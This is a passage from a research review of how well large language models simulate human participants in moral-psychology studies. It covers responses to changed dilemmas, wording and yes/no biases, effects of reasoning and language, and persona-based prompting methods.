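Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on their 302 dilemmas and asked people about 20 of them. Most of the models' average shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. The human shifts, given earlier, went in the same direction.

| Change to the dilemma | People's average shift (95% interval) | Models' average shift |
|---|---|---|
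| Someone close to you is affected | 12.2 points (5 to 19) | 5.3 points |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points (4 to 18) | 6.5 points |
| A benefit spelled out | 8.3 points (4 to 13) | 10.4 points |

The last column averages the 22 models over the 108 dilemmas that have all three changed versions. People appear to respond most to relationships and models to consequences. Sauter and Schirmer connect this difference with the one between fast intuition and slow reasoning. Family ties and suffering appeal to intuition, while the clause about benefits states an argument in words, which seems to suit a system trained on text. Sauter and Schirmer's instructions told participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have strengthened the contrast.

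The evidence for the human order is weak because the three intervals overlap so much that another sample of people or dilemmas could easily produce a different one. The evidence for the models' order is stronger. The human survey covered only four moral rules (against killing, depriving people of freedom and breaking the law, and in favour of doing one's duty), but the models' averages for those rules are similar, at 9.5 points for consequences, 7.4 for suffering and 5.8 for relationships.

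Model size also matters. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters shifted by only 3.1 points when someone close was affected. The two DeepSeek models, with 671 billion parameters each, shifted by 10.7 points, close to the human figure. Weak responses to family ties may therefore occur mostly in small models, though GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, shifted by only 4.7 points.

A model's average shift can match people's even if the model shifts on the wrong dilemmas. To check this, Sauter and Schirmer calculated, for each kind of change, the rank correlation between people's shifts and each model's shifts across the 20 dilemmas. Most of the correlations are low, but the data were unlikely to show a close match even if one existed. The sampling error described in the previous section, about 12 points for a single dilemma, is as large as the average human shift. With only 20 dilemmas,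 a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.7.

These uncertainties make it risky to pick out the best model. The highest of the 66 correlations is 0.61, but the highest would probably still reach about 0.5 if the models' shifts were unrelated to people's. The overall pattern is slightly more informative, since the correlations average 0.17 and 48 are positive, which suggests a weak match. But all 66 depend on the same noisy human answers, so they are not independent evidence.

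Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model can agree with people on the neutral dilemmas without shifting as they do. They classed each neutral judgement as rule-breaking, rule-keeping or ambiguous, and counted how often a model's class matched that of the human majority. OpenHermes-2.5, a small open model, matched the majority on only 35% of dilemmas but had some of the highest correlations with human shifts. GPT-4.1 matched it on 50%, yet its correlation with human shifts for consequences was slightly negative.

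The two kinds of agreement are related, though. Across the 22 models, a model's agreement rate correlates at about 0.6 with the average of its three shift correlations. Part of this correlation may be an artefact of using the neutral judgement to calculate both measures. A researcher choosing a model could reasonably start with those that agree with people on neutral vignettes, but would still have to test whether they shift as people do.

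Individual dilemmas show both failures more clearly than the averages do. One dilemma is about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Spelling out the harm that a ban would prevent moved people moderately, but it moved some models from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. Mentioning sleepless nights and anxiety did the same to several GPT-4 and Claude models. In a dilemma about assisted dying, describing the patient's agony moved people but hardly affected most models. Models also responded little to changes of context in a dilemma about a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, although every change moved people a long way.

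Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety training holds the models back on assisted dying, and that training to follow instructions makes them treat the order as binding. The survey cannot test either idea. The cases show that a plausible average can mislead. Two complete reversals and 18 dilemmas with no shift give an average shift of 10 points, which is about the same as people's, but no person's judgements shift in that pattern.

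Sauter and Schirmer took part of their method from *MoCa* (Nie et al., 2023), which tested models on stories from published psychology experiments. Newer models agreed better with people overall, but they still weighted the factors varied in the experiments differently than people did.

### Too little response to a changed meaning

Much of the optimism about simulated participants comes from a single correlation of 0.95, which Dillion and colleagues found in 2023 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and human ratings. Schröder and colleagues tested whether that agreement would hold after small edits. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios while keeping most of the words in each. A final sample of 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

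| Behaviour, before and after the edit | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Taking a shortcut / running on a marathon course in order to win | −2.5 → 1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |
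| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour / mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, responded to the edit about the rats but not to the other four. The results for all 30 scenarios follow the same pattern.

| | Average shift, ignoring direction | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
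| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Schröder and colleagues attribute the results to how models learn. Training encourages a model to treat similar wording alike, but doesn't guarantee that it will treat similar meanings alike. On that view, the old scenarios were easy for models because they resembled the training data, and the edits exposed the difference between similar wording and similar meaning.

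The near-perfect correlations on the original wording are weaker evidence than they are usually taken to be. People rated all 30 original behaviours as either clearly good (2.4 or higher) or clearly bad (about −2 or lower). A program that gave every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would correlate with those ratings at 0.99, as highly as the best models. The original scenarios therefore tested little more than the ability to tell good acts from bad ones. Dillion and colleagues' full set also included mild offences, such as yelling at a server, so their correlation of 0.95 may have been harder to achieve. But a model could correlate highly with people across very different acts and still ignore context entirely.

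Some of the edits are absurd, so it is unclear what the human shifts mean. In one edited scenario, a man stops his wife from leaving earth and meeting aliens. Its average rating was −0.1, and the ratings varied more than for the original, so some participants may just have been puzzled. A model might also have treated a strange word as a typo and rated the corrected sentence, although people and models were both told that strange wording was not a mistake.

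Absurdity does not explain the main result, however, because the gap between people and GPT-4o mini is as wide for edited sentences about ordinary behaviour as it is for the full set. At least eleven of the edited sentences describe such behaviour, including giving away a coat in warm weather, copying a classmate's notes and looking for the key to a briefcase. On those eleven, people's ratings shifted by 2.7 points on average and GPT-4o mini's by 0.45.

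A stronger objection is that the models are old. All four date from 2024 or earlier or build on models that do, and Schröder and colleagues themselves say that larger models now make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites. A current model would probably notice that "rightfully" has replaced "wrongfully", but the old results cannot show whether it would move its rating about as far as people do. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026, though one would take little work because the human ratings are public.

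Experiments with newer models show that a model can recognise a morally relevant fact without it affecting the model's decision. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models, acting as simulated participants, a case in which two patients need the same kidney and Patient B has a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking. The models rated B's responsibility for the habit at an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.42 for people. Most people gave the kidney to Patient A, but the models mostly opted to choose at random and called it unfair to take B's behaviour into account.

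A study that asked only about responsibility would have made these models look like excellent simulators. In terms of the weighted-feature models described earlier, they detect the drinking but give it a weight near zero in the allocation. They also give too much weight to Patient B's lack of access to information about the health risk, which reduced B's responsibility more in their judgements than in people's. Hosseini and colleagues had asked for simulated participants, and a hospital that used these models to predict public reaction to an allocation rule would get the wrong answer, even though many doctors would prefer an adviser that judges this way.

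### Too much response to an unchanged meaning

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested whether models change their moral advice when only the form of the question changes. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes their four studies. The first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people in the United States on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. The second, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The third used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. According to the abstract of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung and her colleagues asked the models to emulate people's decisions or to advise on them, so the results are relevant to simulators as well as advisers.

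The first bias is a preference for inaction. People have it too, as the trolley problem shows, but it was stronger in the models. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether or not it required action. Models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but in 99.25% of cases when it only required leaving things as they were. A simulation that used only problems where the unselfish option is inaction would make people seem far more unselfish than they are.

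The second bias is a tendency to answer "no". In the everyday conflicts, reversing the question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. The four models' answers changed by 9.8 to 33.7 points, as 404 Media reports. Such a model may answer "no" when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and "no" again when asked whether to stay in the meeting.

*Acquiescence bias* is people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for it in five models and found the opposite. In English, replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. The models were a generation old at the time.

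*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) repeated the test on ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 established dilemmas and 1.35 million requests. The study kept the stories the same but varied whether the question was about approving or opposing a course of action, and whether "yes" came first or second in the list of answers. If a model has a settled view and answers "yes" to approving, it should answer "no" to opposing.

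Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off fell far short of this. With "yes" first in the list, it endorsed a course of action 91 points less often when doing so required answering "yes" rather than "no". With "no" first, the gap was about 49 points. The average, 70 points, measures the bias towards the word "no". Half the difference, 21 points, measures the bias towards the last answer in the list. The model gave fewer usable answers than planned, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a bias of this size would be large enough to hide any contextual shift in this section.

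With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna had a gap of only 8 points, which could be chance. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B, varying which letter stood for which verdict. In this test the model showed a 42-point bias towards the affirmative verdict, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Presumably a bias against the word "yes" had masked this in the ordinary test. This may make the newer model look more like an agreeable human respondent, but its bias is far larger than the 4.6 points in Cheung's human participants.

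Huang's data suggest that format biases do not raise or lower every answer equally, and so do not cancel when a researcher subtracts the base judgement. The two forms of the question gave the same answer when a model strongly favoured one side of a dilemma, but different answers when it was nearly undecided. A change of context that makes a dilemma more finely balanced will therefore also make the answer more sensitive to format, and part of the measured shift will be an artefact.

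Asking for free text avoids much of the problem. When Huang let the models state their decision in their own words and had another model classify it, 97.5% of the replies contained a clear commitment. The decisions also agreed well with separate numerical ratings by the same model (a median correlation of 0.87). This shows that a model can have a stable judgement even when its yes-or-no answers are unstable, but it doesn't show whether that judgement resembles people's.

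Harmless changes to the story itself have given mixed results. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine pairs. But in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, retelling a forum post changed between 21% and 27% of verdicts. The difference is not surprising, because the forum posts were longer, the retellings changed more of the text, and a model could choose among five verdicts instead of two. Ten pairs are also too few to rule out a flip rate of 20% or more.

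Hosseini and colleagues found that models were much less willing to say that Patient B was "at fault" for missing out on the kidney than that B was "responsible" for it. People made no comparable distinction. A simulated participant needs to use these words as ordinary people do, even though a philosopher might defend the models' distinction because someone can be responsible for an outcome without deserving blame.

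Earlier studies found similar results. Schröder and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Garcia and colleagues in which framing moved models' moral judgements more than people's. Hosseini and colleagues cite Almeida and colleagues (2024) for the finding that models vary less than people and exaggerate majority effects. If a model gives the majority answer nearly every time, a context that raises an answer's share among people from 45% to 55% will shift the model's answers much more than people's.

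Overreacting to the form of a question and underreacting to edits in a scenario probably have different causes. In Cheung and colleagues' fourth study, the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 had strong biases towards inaction and towards "no", while the base model and Centaur did not. That suggests that tuning a model to behave like an assistant introduces or amplifies these biases. But Centaur was one of the models that responded too little to Schröder and colleagues' edits, so choosing it would fix only the first problem. Similarly, asking each question in both directions and averaging the answers cancels a pull towards "no", but it does not make a model more sensitive to edits that change the meaning, such as the difference between "shaved" and "shamed".

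### Pushing a man and pulling a lever

The contrast between the lever and the footbridge should be easy for a model to reproduce, since people have discussed it in print for decades. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced the human difference in judgement between personal harm, such as a push, and impersonal harm, such as pulling a lever, though the human comparison group had only 30 people. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two later OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, by asking each for advice 1,000 times on each dilemma. Unlike GPT-4o, o1-mini reasons before it answers.

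| Model | Advises pulling the lever | Advises pushing the man | Gap | Gap if only clear yes-or-no answers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 0.0% | 42 points | 57 points |
| o1-mini | 99.2% | 40.1% | 59 points | 33 points |

In the human experiments described earlier, the gap ranged from 41 to 48 points. Both models clearly shift in the human direction, but the table does not show which comes closer, because GPT-4o often avoided a clear answer about the lever and o1-mini refused a third of the questions about the push. o1-mini shows the larger gap if refusals count as a failure to approve; otherwise GPT-4o does.

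The starting points matter more for a simulation. GPT-4o never advised pushing the man, whereas 10% to 48% of people in those experiments accepted the push. A simulated population built from GPT-4o's answers would contain nobody who approved, so no change of context could lower approval further. Success on these two cases is also weak evidence that a model would succeed on new vignettes, because it may have learned the usual answers, and the usual explanation of why they differ, from its training data.

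### What reasoning before the answer changes

Users can often switch a model's written reasoning on or off. The evidence that reasoning reduces the effect of irrelevant changes is stronger than the evidence that it helps the model notice and respond to changes in meaning.

Sauter and Schirmer repeated their experiment with reasoning on for two of their models.

| Shift towards breaking the rule | GPT-5.1, reasoning off | GPT-5.1, reasoning on | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on |
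|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit spelled out | 5.3 points | 6.2 | 17.5 | 11.6 |
| Vivid suffering | 3.7 points | 3.1 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Someone close affected | 4.7 points | 3.3 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

Reasoning changed only one of the six shifts by more than 1.5 points. It made Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, less responsive to consequences, which brought the model closer to the human average of 8.3. GPT-5.1 stayed below the human averages for all three kinds of change. Reasoning did not make it more responsive to family ties or suffering, where it was furthest from those averages.

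The verdicts in Madur's 100 scenarios were similarly stable. Turning on reasoning changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are noise, since verdicts differed between three runs of the same scenario in up to 7% of cases even when the settings were unchanged. The moral theory given for the verdict, such as utilitarianism, changed more often than the verdict itself, which is a reason not to treat the stated theory as the cause of the verdict.

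Reasoning had a larger effect on hard cases than the averages suggest. Without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 out of 10 pairs of models agreed, rising to 6.7 with reasoning. The evidence for this rise is only suggestive, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran. Reasoning may also have made DeepSeek more consistent when only a detail such as nationality or religion changed. Its verdicts differed in three of ten sets of scenarios without reasoning and in one with it. Madur collected no human answers, so these results do not show whether reasoning makes models judge more like people.

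Reasoning most clearly reduces the effect of question format. In Huang's experiment, it reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap from 91 points to about 21. In the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most intensive reasoning setting nearly eliminated the bias towards the last answer but left the bias towards the word "no" in place.

On the kidney dilemmas, reasoning raised most models' ratings of Patient B's responsibility, bringing them closer to people's. If it affected the allocation at all, it moved it further towards a random choice, and so further from people's choices. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign that the models apply a stable principle and are not merely reasoning too little. If so, more computing power will not close the gap. The model would need a different instruction or different training to answer as someone who does not share the principle.

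Comparing such experiments is complicated because a model may hardly reason even with reasoning turned on. In Madur's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 tokens of reasoning, roughly two sentences, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its low setting used no reasoning in 96.5% of replies. When an experiment finds that reasoning made no difference, the model may not have reasoned, so researchers need to report how much reasoning it used.

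Careful thought did not reduce order effects in people, so a model whose reasoning removed them would simulate people less accurately, even though its answers would be steadier.

### The language of the question

Switching languages changes models' moral judgements, but not necessarily in the way it changes people's. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Speakers of each language had also judged one set of the dilemmas. If prompting a model in a language led it to judge as that language's speakers do, its judgements should match theirs about equally well in all six languages.

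| Language | Agreement with native speakers' majority judgements (F1 score, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation errors cannot explain the differences, because these dilemmas existed in all six languages from the start, but poor command of a language might. With two possible answers and evenly split human judgements, a program that always gave the same answer would score 0.33, about the same as the models in Hindi. A score that low may therefore mean that a model tended to give one answer or misunderstood the text, rather than that it has a distinct set of moral views. The models were also fairly small, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

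The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second model classify the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer of the 13. Weighing outcomes was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties was most common. They conclude that changing the prompt's language changes a model's verdicts without giving it the moral outlook of that language's speakers. So prompting in Arabic is a poor way to simulate Arabic speakers.

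None of this tests the foreign-language effect that people show on the footbridge dilemma, which depends on the reader's history with the language. A native Italian speaker shows the effect when reading the dilemma in English, but a native English speaker reading the same text does not. A model has no first language in that sense, and it cannot tell from the English text alone which reader to simulate. To reproduce the effect, the prompt would have to specify the reader's language background.

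## Simulating people by prompting

Researchers can simulate a participant by putting facts about a person, such as their language background, in a prompt. This is the simplest method because it needs no training and works with any chatbot. More detailed descriptions have improved predictions of people's opinions, but have done little to improve predictions of what people do when money is at stake.

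### The basic recipe

A prompt for the hostage dilemma could look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Persona | I am a 46-year-old nurse from Ohio. I have two children and go to church most weeks. |
| Study instructions | Read the situation and choose what you would do. Do not assume details that the text leaves out. |
| Vignette | The neutral version or the family version |
| Response scale | (A) I refuse to kill the leader. (B) I kill the leader. |

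The instructions and scale should match what the human participants saw, but the researcher varies the order of the answers to cancel any preference the model has for a particular letter. Each persona judges each version in a new session. Nothing carries over between sessions, so the same simulated nurse can judge both versions without noticing the change, which is impossible with human participants. The measured shift is therefore not affected by chance differences between two groups of people.

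The researcher also has to decide how many answers to draw for each persona. Drawing twenty answers for the nurse instead of one gives a more precise estimate of how the model answers for that description, but it doesn't add nineteen more people to the sample. A simulated sample of 1,000 should therefore include many personas.

The personas also need to occur in the right proportions. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, took theirs from the respondents to a national survey, a method they call silicon sampling. If P(b) is the share of the population that fits persona b, the simulated share of rule-breaking answers to vignette x is

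share = Σ P(b) × p(a\* | b, x)

and the contextual shift is

shift = Σ P(b) × [p(a\* | b, v(x)) − p(a\* | b, x)]

Sampling from a survey corrects only P(b). If the model incorrectly predicts how nurses in Ohio respond to a threat to their family, sampling the right number of nurses will not correct that prediction.

Small changes to the prompt can alter the result, so a researcher could keep rewording the prompt until the expected effect appears. To avoid this, Aher and colleagues adjusted their prompts before looking at any outcomes, using only the validity rate, which is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted answers. Once that rate was close to 1, they fixed the wording and ran the experiment.

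### Keeping earlier answers in the session

Order effects cannot appear if the model judges each vignette in a fresh session. To simulate a participant who judges the footbridge case and then the switch case, the researcher must include the first vignette and the model's answer to it in the second prompt. The researcher gives half the personas this order and the other half the reverse, then compares the two groups' ratings of the switch case.

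Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built software that makes this choice explicit. A study consists of two operations. "Show" presents information, and "Ask" poses a question and collects the answer. By default, everything a participant has seen and answered stays in the prompt for later questions. A researcher can switch this off for a single question. The participant still sees the earlier material when answering it, but later prompts omit that question and its answer.

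The two operations make it easy to run the test of consistency reasoning proposed earlier. The program shows the footbridge case without asking for a verdict, then asks only about the switch case. With a model, the researcher could also insert a verdict on the footbridge case that the model did not give, then check whether approval and disapproval affect its verdict on the switch case differently. This would show how the model produces an order effect. Finding out whether people produce theirs in the same way would still require a human experiment.

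### Names and demographic facts

The smallest persona is a name, and Aher and colleagues used only a title and surname to simulate psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963. Milgram's participants believed they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks, and an experimenter told them to continue whenever they hesitated. In the simulation, the model wrote what "Mr. Lopez" did at each of 30 shock levels, and a second prompt classified the text as obeying or refusing. The program included the full history of previous steps in the model's input each time.

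Of Milgram's 40 participants, 26 (65%) continued to the end, compared with 75 of the 100 simulated ones. With so few people, chance could easily explain the gap. The timing of refusals also matched. Among Milgram's participants, they peaked when the victim began pounding on the wall at 300 volts, and 23 of the 25 simulated participants who stopped early did so after that point.

The model had almost certainly seen descriptions of Milgram's experiment in its training data. Aher and colleagues therefore wrote a new scenario in which participants must keep a drowsy driver awake by submerging the driver in water. Again 75 of 100 simulated participants obeyed to the end, and refusals rose when the driver stopped driving and honked the horn. This makes it less likely that the model was reproducing a famous result. But the new scenario has the same structure as Milgram's, and there are no human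 data for it, so nobody knows whether 75% of people would obey.

Titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." can also influence simulated choices too much. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Simulated men accepted an offer of $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man 20% of the time. Experiments with people have often found gender differences in this game, but the differences are inconsistent. The titles alone produced a 40-point gap, which looks more like a stereotype than a finding about men and women.

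The exactly correct answers mentioned earlier are a different failure, which Aher and colleagues call the hyper-accuracy distortion. When real people estimated the melting point of aluminium, which is 660°C, their median guess was 240°C, and the middle half of the guesses spanned more than 500 degrees. The distortion grew as OpenAI trained its models further to be helpful and truthful, but the company had not published enough detail to confirm that this training was the cause. The distortion matters for moral vignettes because people's verdicts can rest on mistaken estimates, such as the inflated repair costs in the stories about Hank.

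Argyle and colleagues turned up to ten facts about each person, including race, age, gender, church attendance, ideology and party, into a first-person description. They then had GPT-3, a base model from 2020, complete a sentence about how the person had voted.

| US presidential election | Republican share, survey | Republican share, GPT-3 | Individual votes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
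| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

These results are good for such a short description, but the description often nearly contained the answer. Among people who called themselves strong supporters of a party, GPT-3 matched 97% of the votes. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, it matched between 53% and 62%, not much better than chance. No single fact about a person settles their answer to the hostage dilemma the way party membership settles most people's votes. Argyle and colleagues claim to simulate only the distribution of answers in a group, not individuals.

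The same description can also affect models differently. Hazra and colleagues describe a pilot in which only one of the models tested reproduced the expected result that economists show a weaker framing effect than laypeople.

### Two-hour interviews

A persona can be much longer, such as a full interview transcript. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,052 adults in the United States. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life history, family, work and views on social issues. Each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, went into the prompt with an instruction to imitate that person. The participants themselves answered surveys, played economic games and took part in five experiments, then did it all again two weeks later.

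On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulated participants gave the same answer as the real person 69% of the time. The real people repeated their own answers 81% of the time when retested, so Park and colleagues report a normalised accuracy of 85%. On the same measure, simulations based on demographic facts reached 71%, and those based on a paragraph participants wrote about themselves reached 70%. As an earlier section showed, a perfect predictor would do better than a person's own retest, so 85% somewhat overstates how close the interview-based simulations come to the limit.

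The five experiments are more relevant here because each compares people's responses under different conditions, and a contextual shift is also a difference in responses between conditions. The table gives each effect size as Cohen's d.

| Original experiment | Subject | People | Interview | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames and Fiske (2015) | Perceived intent and blame for harm | 9.45 | 12.59 | 13.43 |
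| Cooney and colleagues (2016) | Fairness and how people feel about an outcome | 0.40 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| Halevy and Halali (2015) | Third parties who intervene in a conflict | 0.90 | 2.98 | 4.22 |
| Rai and colleagues (2017) | Dehumanising victims and willingness to harm them | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Schilke and colleagues (2015) | Power and trust | 0.33 | 2.97 | 5.52 |

Four of the five effects in the "People" column, all except Rai and colleagues', were statistically significant, and the interview-based simulations found the same four. The demographic simulations also produced a significant effect in Rai and colleagues' experiment. Across the five experiments, the effects in people and in the interview-based simulations correlated at 0.98.

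That correlation depends heavily on the first row. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.75, which means little with four experiments. The human effect of 9.45 is also implausibly large, and a later revision of the paper gives 0.90 as the largest of the five effects. The revision repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and combined the interviews with the participants' survey answers. This gave a correlation of 0.92, but using a paragraph each participant had written did about as well.

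The richer personas made the effect sizes more accurate. Demographic simulations exaggerated effects by a median factor of 8.2, while simulations that combined interviews and surveys exaggerated them by 4.9. Part of this exaggeration arises because simulated people vary too little, which inflates Cohen's d. If a change of context raises ratings by half a point, d is 0.33 when the standard deviation is 1.5 points and 1.0 when it is 0.5. A simulation can therefore get the shift in scale points right and still exaggerate d several times, so a study should report both the shift and d.

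Interviews did not help predict choices in the economic games, in which people decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts, 0.29 with interview and survey together, and 0.28 from guessing the average choice for everybody. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when the incentives change. If so, moral vignettes may have the same problem, since someone can sincerely say that all lives count equally and still choose their own family.

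Detailed personas have not always captured individuals. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", simulations of particular people, did not replicate those people's views.

### Playing a participant and forecasting a result

A researcher can also describe the whole experiment and ask the model to predict the result, instead of having it play one participant at a time and calculating the shift from its answers. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) did this for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts.

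A model that forecasts people's judgements well may still simulate individual participants poorly. It may correctly forecast that fewer people will approve of pulling the lever after judging the footbridge case, because its training data include articles about order effects. When the same model plays Ms. Olson, though, it may approve of pulling the lever whichever case comes first. Forecasting takes less compute when the only aim is to estimate an average shift, but it produces no individual answers or reasoning to inspect.

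Forecasts may also be worse for moral questions than for others. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report 78% accuracy over 276 field experiments, with more difficulty on those involving ethical dilemmas or social norms.

The largest test of simulated participants also tried to predict results, but by having the model play the participants. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would answer under each condition, and the researchers used the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasts did.

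*Nature* has since published a version of this work with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author, as Bickley notes in a commentary. It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation was also high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone does not explain it. This is the best evidence that prompting can track how people respond to a changed text.

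The predictions were systematically too large, however. A correlation does not detect this, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. The usual remedy is to take experiments with known results and find the factor k that best converts predictions into real effects:

k = Σ (predicted × actual) / Σ (predicted²)

Suppose a model predicts shifts of 10, 20 and 30 points, and the real shifts were 6, 10 and 14. Then the correction factor k is 680/1,400, or about 0.49, and a predicted family shift of 25 points is corrected to about 12. The correction works only if the model exaggerates all effects by a similar factor. In Park and colleagues' original table, the interview-based simulations exaggerated one effect by a third and another ninefold. Those figures are in Cohen's d, so they partly reflect differences in spread, but they are still a reason not to take a correction factor from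 unrelated experiments.

The published version also includes 15 megastudies, which typically test many treatments against the same outcome, and the correlations for these were lower. Choosing between versions of one hostage dilemma is more like a megastudy than a collection of experiments on different subjects, so the correlation would probably be lower than 0.85.

Simulations are also less reliable for interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. *The AI interviewer* cites a project in which Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Many findings about moral context are interactions. For instance, using a foreign language makes people more willing to push the man but not reliably more willing to pull the lever.

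### Exaggerated groups and missing motives

Personas often exaggerate differences between groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated survey respondents tended to do this for demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Park and colleagues' revised paper shows the same exaggeration for politics. The average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants, 0.57 in simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 in simulations based on interviews and surveys.

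A moral experiment would have the same problem. If conservative personas all favour the family and liberal ones all treat strangers equally, the simulation will show a political divide over the hostages that may hardly exist in reality. The sample average could still look right because the two errors may cancel out.

Prompting can also fail to reproduce an influence that works on people. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to process information in a way that leads to a desired conclusion. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments on motivated reasoning with ten models. In one of the original experiments, people read about an energy law and learned which party's leaders supported it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position. In another, people followed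 their party on oil drilling and immigration only after reading that the parties were deeply divided, and also rated their own side's arguments as stronger.

None of the models matched these patterns well. Pate and colleagues compared people's and models' average answers under each condition using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, 18 had too few usable answers, often because the models declined to give an opinion. Only 3 of the other 22 showed a significant positive correlation, and the highest was 0.53. In the experiment on party divisions, the models got the direction of change right in 17% to 54% of conditions, while guessing among "up", "down" and "no change" would be right about a third of the time.

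The models had no persona in the main test, which made it a hard one for them. A reminder to justify one's party affiliation can hardly motivate a respondent who has no party, and Pate and colleagues had to assume that models lean left and compare them with Democratic participants. They added demographic facts for some models in an experiment about fracking and nanotechnology, and report that this supported their conclusion. Most of the models were small or old, and the topics were policies, not moral vignettes. The results justify checking for a motivational effect before relying on one, but they do not show that a current model with a detailed partisan persona would fail to produce it.

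### Why a few facts say little about a reaction

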